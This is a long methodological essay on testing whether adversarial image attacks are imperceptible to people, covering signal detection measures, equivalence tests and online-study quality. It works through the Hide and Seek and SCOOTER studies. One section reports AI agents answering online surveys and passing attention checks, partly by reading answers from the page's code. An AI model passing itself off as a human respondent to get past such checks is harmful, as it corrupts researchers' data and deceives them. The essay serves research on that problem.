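The curve rises gradually, so researchers have to choose a level of performance and call the size of change that produces it the threshold. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* gives 75% correct as an example. The just noticeable difference is this kind of threshold for the difference between two items. If researchers set it at a d′ of 1, as Landy does in one example, people comparing two items that differ by that amount pick the right one 76% of the time.

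A change below the just noticeable difference can still be visible some of the time. If d′ grows in proportion to the size of the change, a change half as large as the just noticeable difference has a d′ of 0.5, and people pick the altered item in 64% of forced choices. This much visibility may be acceptable to an attacker who needs to fool one user once, but it may be too much for one who needs to get thousands of images past an auditor.

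For brightness, loudness and many other qualities, the just noticeable difference grows roughly in proportion to the original intensity, which is known as Weber's law, so adding one lamp to ten is about as noticeable as adding ten to a hundred.

The quickest way to find a threshold is adjustment, in which observers move a slider until they can just see or hear the change. Observers can't gain by guessing, because no answer is scored as right or wrong. But the method does not control the criterion, which is how sure observers must be before they report a change, so a cautious observer will move the slider further than a bold one who is equally sensitive.

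Adaptive staircases take longer but can be combined with forced choice. With a fixed set of sizes, researchers waste many trials on sounds that are plainly audible or inaudible, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's laboratory notes on hearing. In a staircase, the change gets smaller after correct answers and larger after mistakes. The simplest version adjusts the size after every answer and settles where people are right half the time, which in forced choice is no better than guessing.

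Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971) sets out rules that settle at other levels. Under one rule, the change shrinks only after two correct answers in a row and grows after any mistake. It settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so p² = 0.5 and p, the chance of one correct answer, is 70.7%. Tan and Pizlo also list a rule that requires four correct answers in a row, which settles at 84.1%. In forced choice, these levels correspond to d′ values of 0.77 and 1.41. Two laboratories using different rules could therefore test the same listeners properly and publish quite different thresholds.

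### Were people without samples harder to fool?

Liu and colleagues used a yes/no task in the two *Hide and Seek* questionnaires that showed single images. They did not calculate d′ or c, but they published the average rates, which are enough for an estimate:

| | Samples from the same dataset | No reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| z(H) | 0.31 | 0.46 |
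| z(F) | −1.15 | −0.72 |
| d′ | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| c | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Both groups leaned towards calling images benign, but the group without samples leaned that way much less. That group was also worse at telling altered images from benign ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that these participants had become "more aggressive" in flagging images. They still concluded from the higher hit rate that their results reject an earlier claim that attacks are likely to escape novices who don't know the dataset.

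The estimated d′, unlike the hit rate, was higher for the participants with samples. If the participants without samples had matched the other group's false-alarm rate of 12.46%, their d′ of 1.18 would have given them a hit rate of about 51%, well below the other group's 62.2%. In an audit of 10,000 images, 100 of them altered, auditors without samples would, at the published rates, catch about six more altered images than auditors with samples, but would wrongly flag about 1,100 more clean ones.

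The slight warping attack is an even clearer case. Participants with samples flagged 17.8% of the warped images, while those without samples flagged 32.6%. Using the average false-alarm rates above, d′ is 0.23 with samples and 0.27 without. Almost all of the increase came from readiness to say "suspicious", and both groups detected the warping poorly.

These values are approximate, because the published rates pool many attacks, six datasets and hundreds of people. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining observers only if they have similar sensitivity and bias. Pooling participants A and B from the memory test, for instance, gives a d′ of about 1.8, although each has a d′ of 2. If people without samples varied more in how suspicious they were, pooling could explain part of the fall from 1.46 to 1.18. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of clean images in these two questionnaires, so we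 can't calculate a margin of error for the fall.

False alarm rates also differed greatly between datasets. They stayed below 5.5% on ImageNet photographs in every questionnaire, but on digits placed over patches of photographs they rose from 30.3% with samples to 48.8% without. The extra suspicion therefore fell on strange-looking datasets and may not extend to ordinary photographs. It was also fairly reasonable, since someone who has never seen such digits cannot know what clean ones look like.

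All the participants were computer science students, so the group without samples doesn't represent true novices well. The most likely interpretation is that samples helped these students tell attacks from the ordinary oddities of a dataset. The higher hit rate among participants without samples is not evidence that they are harder to fool.

### What a study has to report

To let others calculate d′, researchers need to report, for each condition, how many altered and how many clean items each observer judged, and how many of each the observer called altered. They should also report the exact question, the order of the items and what observers knew about the share of altered items. For same/different and ABX tasks, they also need to state which decision rule they assumed observers used.

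Counts are more useful than percentages partly because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. An observer who flags none of ten clean images then has a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and one who flags none of 100 has a rate of 0.5%. If their hit rates are the same, the second observer's d′ is almost 0.9 higher. A study with only a handful of clean images per person can't estimate sensitivity well, however many altered ones it includes.

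Confidence ratings are also worth collecting, because the formula for d′ removes bias fully only if the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, and researchers cannot test that with a single pair of rates. If observers answer on a scale from "surely unaltered" to "surely altered", researchers can use each step of the scale as a cutoff and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cutoff. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without requiring equal widths, and equals the proportion correct that an unbiased observer would reach in forced choice.

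None of this is possible without clean trials. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". In the camouflage study by Duan and colleagues, for instance, participants rejected 19.3% of the camouflaged images as unnatural. Their d′ is zero if they would have rejected the same share of clean photographs, about 0.8 if they would have rejected 5%, and about 1.5 if 1%. The last figure is roughly the average sensitivity of the *Hide and Seek* participants who had samples.

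## Showing that people cannot tell the difference

Even a study with many clean trials only estimates how well people can tell altered items from unaltered ones. Calling an attack imperceptible means claiming that their true ability to do so is zero or too small to matter. Researchers often support this claim by reporting no significant difference, which is weak evidence that no difference exists.

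### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if that assumption is true, and researchers usually reject the assumption when p falls below 0.05. Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) that a higher p-value does not show that there is no difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

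Suppose participants make 20 forced choices between an altered and an unaltered image, and pick the altered one 12 times. That is 60% correct, with a p-value of about 0.5, so it does not differ significantly from guessing. But the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 78%, and at 78% people would see the change fairly well. The same 60% from 2,000 choices would be strong evidence that people can see a difference. Relying on significance therefore rewards bad studies, because a researcher who hopes to find no difference is more likely to succeed with fewer participants.

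Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become significant. With a million forced choices, a score of 50.1% would differ significantly from guessing.

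### Two one-sided tests

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a difference is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance, since no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and needs evidence to reject that. Because the difference could go in either direction, this takes two one-sided tests. In forced choice with a margin of 5 percentage points around 50%, one test has to reject a true rate of 45% or less, and the other a true rate of 55% or more. If both p-values are below 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the true rate is between 45% and 55%. If the true rate is actually outside that range, the researcher will reach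 this conclusion at most 5% of the time.

A shortcut is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

The study by Xiao and colleagues of the attack that moves pixels makes a good worked example. Their participants chose the altered image as the more realistic one in 47.01% of 2,740 judgements. If the judgements are independent, the standard error is

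√(0.4701 × 0.5299 / 2740) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. The result is 3.1 standard errors below 50%, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 in an ordinary test. Participants therefore did prefer the originals slightly. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from about 45.4% to 48.6%. It fits inside a margin of ±5 points, which runs from 45% to 55%, but not inside a margin of ±3, which starts at 47%.

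With the wider margin, the result is both significantly different from 50% and equivalent to it. Both can be true because the first test is for whether any preference exists, and the second is for whether it is big enough to matter. Lakens lists three other possible outcomes: equivalent and not significantly different, significantly different and not equivalent, and neither, which was the outcome for the 20 forced choices above.

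### Choosing the margin

Xiao and colleagues did not set a margin, so their phrase "almost indistinguishable" has no fixed meaning. A later attack paper, *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), uses similarly loose wording. It reports that participants selected its altered faces as reasonable-looking in 39.14% of trials and calls this "close to random guess", although it is almost 11 points below 50%. Both papers also print "± 1.96%" after their results, even though the rates and the numbers of judgements differ. The figure may be the number of standard errors in a 95% interval, copied in place of the interval itself. For the 2018 result, the correct figure is about ±1.87 points, again assuming independent judgements.

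Lakens recommends fixing the margin before collecting data and stating it wherever a paper claims equivalence. Ideally, the margin comes from theory or from weighing costs and benefits. In drug development, regulators often set it, for example by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. Without such a guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This fallback is sensible in psychology but poor for security, because a team that recruits fewer people gets a wider margin and an easier test of its own attack. Lakens answers that a very wide margin at least makes it obvious how little the study can rule out.

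The margin for an attack should depend on what happens when people notice the attack. Suppose participants must say which of two images is altered, and the margin is ±5 percentage points. The upper limit, 55% correct, corresponds to a d′ of 0.18. An auditor with that sensitivity who wrongly flags 10% of clean images would flag about 13.5% of altered ones. Out of 1,000 altered images, that is 35 more than the auditor would flag by guessing at the same rate, and those 35 would be hard to find among the false alarms. A company might accept ±5 points as "unnoticed" for this auditor but want a narrower margin where a single suspicious image triggers an investigation.

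### How many judgements it takes

The power of an equivalence test is the chance that an attack passes when people truly cannot notice it. For two separate groups whose true averages are equal, Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of observations needed in each:

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin in standard deviations, α is the accepted risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and β is the accepted risk of missing it. The z values are the matching positions on the standard bell curve. With α at 5% and β at 20% (80% power), the z values are 1.645 and 1.282, so n is about 17.1/Δ². A margin of 0.2 standard deviations needs 429 observations per group, and halving the margin to 0.1 takes about four times as many, 1,713.

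The same reasoning applied to forced choice gives these figures. The last column again treats the judgements by Xiao and colleagues' participants as independent.

| Margin around 50% | d′ at the edge of the margin | Judgements needed for 80% power | Is the 2018 result (47.01%) equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 0.36 | 214 | Yes |
| ±5 points | 0.18 | 856 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| ±3 points | 0.11 | 2,379 | Not shown (p = 0.50) |
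| ±1 point | 0.04 | about 21,400 | Not shown (p = 0.98) |

(The d′ column does not apply to the 2018 study, in which participants judged realism.)

With 2,740 independent judgements, an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would pass at ±3 points about 87% of the time. The 2018 study was therefore large enough for that margin, and the attack probably failed because participants slightly preferred the originals. The chance of passing falls quickly as the true rate moves away from 50%. At 48%, which is still inside the margin, it is only about 27%.

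A study with fewer than about 270 judgements cannot show equivalence within a margin of ±5 points, whatever the participants answer, because the 90% interval around 50% extends beyond that margin. Many of the user studies in the appendices of attack papers are near or below this size.

### Repeated judgements and mixed-effects models

All these calculations assume that each judgement is independent, but the same person judges many images, and several people judge the same image. A suspicious participant gives many suspicious answers, and a photograph with odd lighting tends to look suspicious to everyone who sees it. Answers from the same person are therefore related, so a hundred of them provide less information than one answer each from a hundred people.

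If each person gives m judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 93 participants in the 2018 study gave about 29 judgements each. If ρ were only 0.05, the standard error would rise from 0.95 to about 1.5 points, and the 90% interval would run from 44.6% to 49.5%, so the attack would fail at ±5 points as well. It would fail at that margin once ρ exceeded about 0.023, which would happen if participants' true rates varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. That much variation is quite plausible. Xiao and colleagues limited each person to 50 judgements, which helps, but they report only the overall rate, so readers can't calculate ρ.

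Researchers can handle both kinds of repetition with a mixed-effects model. For ratings, a simple version is

rating = average for real images + gap × altered + person + image + noise

where "altered" is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one. The "person" term allows some people to be more suspicious than others, and the "image" term allows some images to look stranger than others. Fuller versions also let the size of the gap vary from person to person. The researcher then runs the equivalence test on the gap, with a standard error that reflects how many people and how many images the study sampled.

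Researchers account for variation among people more often than variation among images. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) says that analyses seldom take the sampling of stimuli into account, despite many warnings. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that the results of such analyses apply to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. Suppose 1,000 people each rate the same 20 altered photographs. The 20,000 ratings give a very precise average for those photographs, but another 20 photographs could have a different average. Recruiting more people would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having so few images.

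### Six attacks and a margin of 0.2

Fazlija and colleagues built these ideas into SCOOTER, a framework for testing attacks that have no pixel budget. Their condition, Δ-imperceptibility, is a claim of equivalence with a margin of Δ. They test it with a mixed-effects model and two one-sided tests, and set Δ at 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2, where higher ratings mean an image looks more real.

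A separate experiment tested each of six attacks, with 346 participants in total after screening. Every participant rated 50 unaltered photographs, drawn at random from a pool of 2,966, and 50 images altered by one attack. This produced 17,300 ratings of unaltered images and 17,300 of altered ones. The participants knew that some images were modified and had seen examples of common edits, so they were more alert than most users would be. Because each person rated both kinds of image, a participant's general suspicion largely cancels out of the difference between the two sets of ratings.

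Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator:

| Attack | Typical change | Success against the model | Mean rating, real images | Mean rating, altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharper edges, deformed background details | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | A new picture loosely based on the original | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
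| SemAdv | A shift in the colours of the whole image | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DA | Altered edges and overly smooth textures | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Distinct patches of new colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Strong recolouring of the whole scene | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

No attack passed, and the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the margin. SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, came third, although Fazlija and colleagues had expected the more sophisticated attacks to look more convincing.

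They also conclude that success against the model does not correlate with imperceptibility. The table suggests a trade-off, though, since the least visible attack fooled the model least often and the most visible one fooled it most often. Ranking the attacks by success and by gap gives a correlation of about 0.7, but with only six attacks that could easily be chance, so the table cannot establish whether the two are related.

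### Does failing the test prove that people noticed?

Fazlija and colleagues describe the six failures as "statistically significant evidence" against earlier claims of imperceptibility. Failing an equivalence test does not in itself prove a difference, since a study with only five participants would fail too. The conclusion is still right here because the gaps are so large. In all six experiments, the one-sided test against the upper limit gave a p-value of 1.000, which means that the reverse test, for a gap greater than 0.2, would give a p-value close to 0. For AdvPP, the published figures imply that the gap exceeds the margin by at least six standard errors.

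The margin is harder to defend. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the real images. The range was widest in the SemAdv experiment, where the averages ran from 0.748 to 1.114 around an overall mean of 0.921. The furthest average was about 0.19 from the mean, and they rounded this to 0.2 to get the margin.

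The margin therefore describes how much an average can move when different people take part. It is unrelated to how much a 0.2-point drop in perceived realism matters to an attacker or a defender. Suppose 95% of an attack's images look exactly as real as the originals, but the other 5% drop from "definitely real" to "definitely modified". The average falls by 0.2 points, which puts the attack right at the margin. That would be good enough for an attacker who needs one image to fool one user, but someone who uploads 1,000 such images would have about 50 that anyone could spot. Differences can also cancel out in an average, for example when some altered images look worse than real ones and others look better.

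The derivation also has two technical weaknesses. The extremes of a simulation depend on how many groups it draws, so more draws would tend to widen the margin. Groups of 50 taken from the same 61 or 74 people also overlap heavily, so their averages vary less than those of fresh groups would. After correction for the overlap, the standard error for a fresh group of 50 is about 0.06, so the margin of 0.2 happens to be about three standard errors.

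Fazlija and colleagues also used the simulations to choose 50 participants per attack. In *How Real Is Real?*, an earlier outline of the project, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) planned to invite 690 people per attack. They wrote that they could not calculate a sample size in advance because the field had no established effect size. The simulations show that averages from 50 people are fairly stable, but they do not give the chance that a truly unnoticeable attack would pass, as a power calculation would. This omission makes no difference with gaps this large, but it could for a future attack that comes close to the margin.

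A further problem is that the average rating of the real photographs, which serve as the reference, ranged from 0.59 alongside AdvPP to 1.03 alongside NCF, even though they came from the same pool in every experiment. That difference of 0.44 is more than twice the margin and much larger than a change of participants would explain. The likely reason is that participants recognise real photographs easily among obvious fakes but doubt every image when the fakes are subtle. Participants also spent more than eight seconds per image in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, compared with about six in the others. Fazlija and colleagues treat the lower ratings of real images as a second sign that an attack is hard to spot.

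As a result, the ratings of altered images alone are not comparable across experiments. SemAdv's altered images have a higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap. If every participant had seen a mixture of all six attacks, they would have had a common reference, but each attack would have affected how they judged the others.

### Would the attacks be less visible against an ordinary model?

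Fazlija and colleagues aimed all six attacks at a hardened model, which had been trained on adversarial examples to resist small pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255. Fooling such a model may require larger changes than fooling an ordinary one. They noticed that the colour changes in their images were more pronounced than those in the samples printed in the original attack papers. They suggest that this may be because the model was hardened, or because the printed samples were chosen to flatter the attacks. They defend using a hardened model as a realistic picture of a secured system and a more demanding test.

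The choice of photographs may have widened the gaps as well. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that methods papers recommend large numbers of stimuli but pay little attention to how researchers choose them. The SCOOTER researchers chose photographs that the hardened model classified correctly with high confidence, then removed any with watermarks, filters or other visible edits. Requiring high confidence stopped attackers from succeeding easily on images the model nearly got wrong, but it also gave the attacks a harder starting point. Removing edited images made the real photographs look cleaner than those in a typical collection.

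To check whether their findings depended on the hardened model, Fazlija and colleagues ran the existing altered images through four ordinary models. They then correlated the number of models each image fooled with people's ratings of how real it looked. The correlations were all close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as a sign that the visibility of the attacks is not specific to the hardened model.

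That does not fully answer the objection, because the attacks had still made every one of those images to fool the hardened model. The test shows only that the changes are about as visible in images that also fool other models as in those that don't. It does not show how small the changes could have been if the attacks had only needed to fool an ordinary model. Finding out would mean generating new images and collecting new ratings, which Fazlija and colleagues decided against because of the money and computing time required. They estimate about $293 per attack for the participants. The computing time comes to roughly 124 hours on a graphics processor for ACA alone.

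Their other reply was a seventh experiment, on the GA-DMI-FSA attack. This attack prepares its images on a set of other models, without access to the hardened one, and looks for the smallest change that works. Fifty participants rated the altered images −0.52 on average and the real ones 0.49. The gap of about 1.0 is the smallest in the seven experiments, but the attack still failed the test.

This is better evidence, because nobody had tuned the changes to the hardened model. But the participants saw only the 108 of 2,966 attempts that fooled that model, and those may well have the largest changes. Gaps against an ordinary model could therefore be smaller than the ones in the table. AdvPP's gap would have to shrink by more than 80% to pass at ±0.2, and NCF's by more than 90%.

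## Validity of studies with online workers

The calculations so far assume that participants looked at the images. Researchers who recruit online can't be sure of this, because they never meet the participants, who use their own screens and usually earn the same fee however carefully they work.

### Why careless answers help the attacker

Careless participants make an effect harder to detect. This works against researchers in most experiments, but it helps those who want to show that an attack goes unnoticed, because they hope to find no effect.

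Suppose that a share r of the participants in a forced-choice study click at random, and the others pick the altered image with probability p. On average, the study will report

(1 − r) × p + r × 0.5

If attentive participants are right 60% of the time and half the participants are careless and guess at random, measured accuracy would be 55%, the edge of a ±5-point margin around the 50% expected by chance. If 60% are careless, it would be 54%, and a large enough study would pass the equivalence test even though attentive people do better than chance. Recruiting more people of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

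Careless participants affect ratings in the same way. Someone who ignores the pictures gives real and altered ones the same average rating, so the gap between the two averages shrinks in proportion to the share of careless participants. For AdvPP, the least visible of the six attacks in SCOOTER's main experiments, about 82% of participants would have to be careless to shrink a gap of 1.11 to the margin of 0.2.

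Random clicking pulls the hit rate towards 50%. If a study reports only that rate, an attack that attentive people catch 90% of the time looks stealthier than it is, and one that they catch 18% of the time looks more visible. Random clicking also pulls the false-alarm rate towards 50%, so d′ falls in both cases.

### The Mechanical Turk run that failed

Liu and colleagues originally planned to run *Hide and Seek* on Mechanical Turk. They tested the side-by-side questionnaire on workers with approval ratings above 95% and paid $0.50 for each of 200 completed questionnaires. As a control, every questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of totally different ones. The detection rate was close to 50% for both kinds of pair.

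Those workers had a d′ of about zero for differences obvious to anyone who looked. Without the control pairs, the researchers might have concluded that people could barely see any of the attacks, including the square patch that students later noticed about 99% of the time. The researchers stopped using Mechanical Turk because of the cost and the poor data.

Low pay is not an obvious explanation. The students took a median of 91 seconds over the same kind of questionnaire, and at that pace $0.50 works out at almost $20 an hour. But workers paid a flat fee earn more per hour the faster they click. The approval threshold may also have filtered out very few people, if researchers on the platform approve nearly everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that researchers on Prolific, a rival platform that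 recruits paid research participants, approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions.

Liu and colleagues blamed fraudulent workers or bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by the researcher Litman, who concluded that much apparent bot activity came from people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money. He also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts, and a buyer would presumably get the account's approval rating too.

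One failed run on Mechanical Turk does not discredit every study done there. In the study by Papernot and colleagues, the workers correctly named nearly all the unaltered digits, so they must have been paying attention.

### AI that answers surveys

AI systems can now take surveys too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running on small open models could pass text and image checks in a test survey, partly because the web page's code revealed the answers.

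These experiments show that AI can answer surveys, but they don't measure how often it does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the danger. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate by Gordon and others that AI agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Gordon works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, and so has an interest in the answer.

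Other evidence suggests that agents are still rare on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that Prolific's own authenticity check flagged none of about 1,800 American respondents and two of about 1,800 British ones.

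People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to detect. Sehgal and colleagues compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers could not see other chatbots, which many of the workers also used. It could also be lower, because they studied only people who used ChatGPT every week.

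Just over half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, the kind that perception studies collect. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) points out that even for text, such tools give probabilities rather than proof. Researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded.

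Random answers make an attack look stealthier, but AI answers may not. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the SCOOTER images on the same scale as people. The gap between its ratings of real and altered images was wider than the human gap for all six attacks. For AdvPP, it was 1.31 compared with 1.11. Adding GPT-4o's answers to the human ones would therefore have made every attack look slightly more visible. A newer model's gap might be wider or narrower, so researchers can't correct for AI answers without knowing which model gave them. AI answers would hardly matter at a rate of 1%, but researchers should still use checks that current agents fail and look for workers who cause problems across several studies.

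### What checks can catch

Fazlija and colleagues used three sets of checks. Participants first had to read five colour-vision images correctly, one of which contained no digit. They then had to find the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs that participants had to rate as modified, and three were images with a written instruction to choose a particular rating. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these six checks.

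Someone guessing would pass the six-pair comprehension check about 11% of the time, while someone choosing ratings at random would pass the attention checks less than 1% of the time. The attention checks are therefore good at removing people who ignore the images completely, but worse at catching people who only glance at them, since a glance is enough to notice severe corruption. All six attention checks appeared in the first three-quarters of the task, so they could not catch anyone who lost interest near the end.

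The checks excluded many people:

| | SemAdv (first attack) | NCF (second attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 128 | 95 |
| Failed the colour check | 17 | 10 |
| Failed the comprehension check | 16 | 14 |
| Failed the attention checks | 5 | 4 |
| Left, did not consent or had technical problems | 16 | 6 |
| Kept | 74 | 61 |

The published counts for the other four attacks don't add up. For example, the researchers report inviting 85 people for DA, keeping 50 and losing 56.

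Everyone who failed the colour check had already told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Many got the image without a digit wrong because they never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests they had not read the instructions. The check was still useful because, as Fazlija and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 outline, colour-blind participants are likely to miss changes in colour and so overestimate how well an attack is hidden.

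The outline also warned against publishing entry requirements, since people may lie to qualify, but the eventual advertisement stated that participants must be fluent in English and not colour-blind. This probably did little harm, because Prolific had already filtered people using their earlier answers.

### How strict should screening be?

Strict screening removes noise that would favour the attacker. But only 58% of the people invited to the first experiment were included in its results, and they may be more careful than the users an attacker would meet. The comprehension check also partly selects for the ability the study measures, because people who are bad at spotting edits are more likely to fail it.

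To test how much this mattered in the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues let seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right continue to the main task, and analysed their ratings separately. Including their ratings moved the average for altered images from −1.67 to −1.65 and the average for real ones from 0.92 to 0.89. These figures imply a gap between real and altered images of about 2.1 for the seven, compared with 2.6 for the others. The seven were worse at telling the images apart but still clearly noticed the attack.

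Stricter filters made little difference either. The researchers tried excluding people who answered unusually fast, gave long runs of the same rating or used the scale in odd ways. Across all combinations of these filters, the average changed by only about 0.015 points for altered images and 0.04 for real ones. Faster participants tended to perform better, so a high minimum time would have removed good observers. Screening could matter more for an attack close to the margin.

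How strictly a study should screen online workers depends on the observer in its threat model. Strict checks are appropriate if that observer is a trained auditor, while a study of ordinary users should exclude only people who are not doing the task at all. In both cases, researchers can fix the exclusion rules in advance and publish the results with and without the excluded people, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the screening.

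### Instructions, time and practice

Instructions can reveal to participants what to look for. SCOOTER recruited people with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and instructed them to rate images with unusual or unnatural colours as modified. Fazlija and colleagues wanted to avoid priming participants, so they made their training examples with ordinary photo filters to avoid favouring any attack. But for the three attacks that change colours, the instructions nearly described the changes participants had to find. Such instructions are appropriate for studying what an auditor who knows about these attacks would notice. To learn what an unsuspecting user would notice, researchers could ask people to do something ordinary with the images, such as describe them, and only afterwards ask whether anything looked odd.

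Time limits usually help the attacker, because people miss more when they see an image briefly. A limit is reasonable if it matches the setting being studied, such as a driver passing a sign. Otherwise, researchers can let participants take as long as they like and record the time taken, or test several exposure times.

Observers usually get better at spotting altered images with practice. Each SCOOTER participant saw 50 images from a single attack and could learn its typical flaws, whereas a user might see only one such image. Random ordering spreads this learning evenly over real and altered images but does not remove it. Comparing participants' first few answers with their later ones would show how much they learned.

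Payment affects effort as well. SCOOTER's final rate was £2.70 for about 18 minutes, or £9 an hour, and people who failed a check received part of the fee. A leaderboard also rewarded correct ratings, so participants had more reason to look closely than someone scrolling through photographs. Paying a fair rate with a bonus for accuracy makes sense for measuring the best that people can do, but a study of ordinary noticing should tie the bonus to the everyday task instead.

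### Screens, samples and chosen images

A dim or low-resolution screen can hide changes to an image, and cheap speakers can hide changes to sound, so some listening tests check for headphones. Fazlija and colleagues allowed only laptops and desktop computers, and asked participants to set the brightness to 100%, switch off blue-light filters and remove tinted glasses. They could not control screen resolution. How a study displays its images also affects what participants can see. *Hide and Seek* shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 pixels square, which could blur fine noise, and enlarged the tiny images to four times their size, which could expose it.

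The SCOOTER participants had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but the differences were not close to large enough to overturn the results in any age group. Quotas can make a sample more representative of the general public, but for many attacks the general public is the wrong population to sample. A study of attacks on medical scans, for instance, needs participants who read scans for a living.

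Researchers who test their own attack can also choose which images to show. If they pick the best-looking ones, screening the workers will not correct the result. It is better to draw images at random from all the successful attacks, and to publish the full set along with the number of failures. Having another team run the attack is better still, although the two teams may get very different results.

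### Why did two studies of cAdv disagree?

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) introduced the recolouring attack cAdv in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. They reported that workers asked to pick the more realistic of two images chose the recoloured one over the original 47.6% of the time. In SCOOTER, participants gave cAdv images an average rating of −1.67, close to "definitely modified", and real images an average of 0.92.

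A rough calculation puts the two results on the same scale. If the SCOOTER ratings followed bell curves with the published spreads, a random real photograph would look more real than a random cAdv image about 96% of the time. People choosing between them would pick the cAdv image as more real about 4% of the time, rather than 47.6%.

The studies differed in almost every respect:

| | Bhattad and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
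|---|---|---|
| Participants | 598 Mechanical Turk workers across all attacks | 61 Prolific participants for cAdv |
| Reported screening | Ignored anyone who finished in under 30 seconds | Colour, comprehension and attention checks |
| Task | Pick the more realistic of two images | Rate how modified one image looks |
| Exposure | Three seconds per pair | No limit, about six seconds per image |
| Instructions | Identify the realistic image | Examples of edits, including unusual colours |
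| Model attacked | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 |
| Attacker's goal | A chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |

Bhattad and colleagues tested four versions of the attack. The highest score was 47.6%, and the version that matches SCOOTER's settings scored 47.3%, so the choice of version explains almost none of the difference between the two studies' results.

Careless workers probably raised the 2019 score, but they can't explain the whole gap. In the same study, workers chose images from one texture attack only 40.6% of the time, so at least 19% of them must have been attentive, even if attentive workers never chose those images. If the same share were attentive for cAdv, those workers must have chosen its images at least 36% of the time, still far above 4%.

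The task could explain more of the difference, since the 2019 workers may have noticed the recolouring and still found both images realistic, as with the bent bicycle frame. But SCOOTER participants judged cAdv images as modified without needing the original, so those images can't have looked very plausible. The instruction about unusual colours may have lowered the SCOOTER ratings, and the three-second limit may have hidden flaws from the 2019 workers, who had about a quarter as much time per image as SCOOTER participants.

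The hardened model is probably the main cause, because cAdv may have needed stronger recolouring to fool it. The matching version of cAdv produced the chosen wrong label 99.8% of the time against the ordinary model, while cAdv succeeded only 31% of the time against the hardened model, even though any wrong label counted. However, the difference in goals is evidence against this explanation, since forcing a particular label, as the attack on the ordinary model did, usually takes a larger change than causing any mistake.

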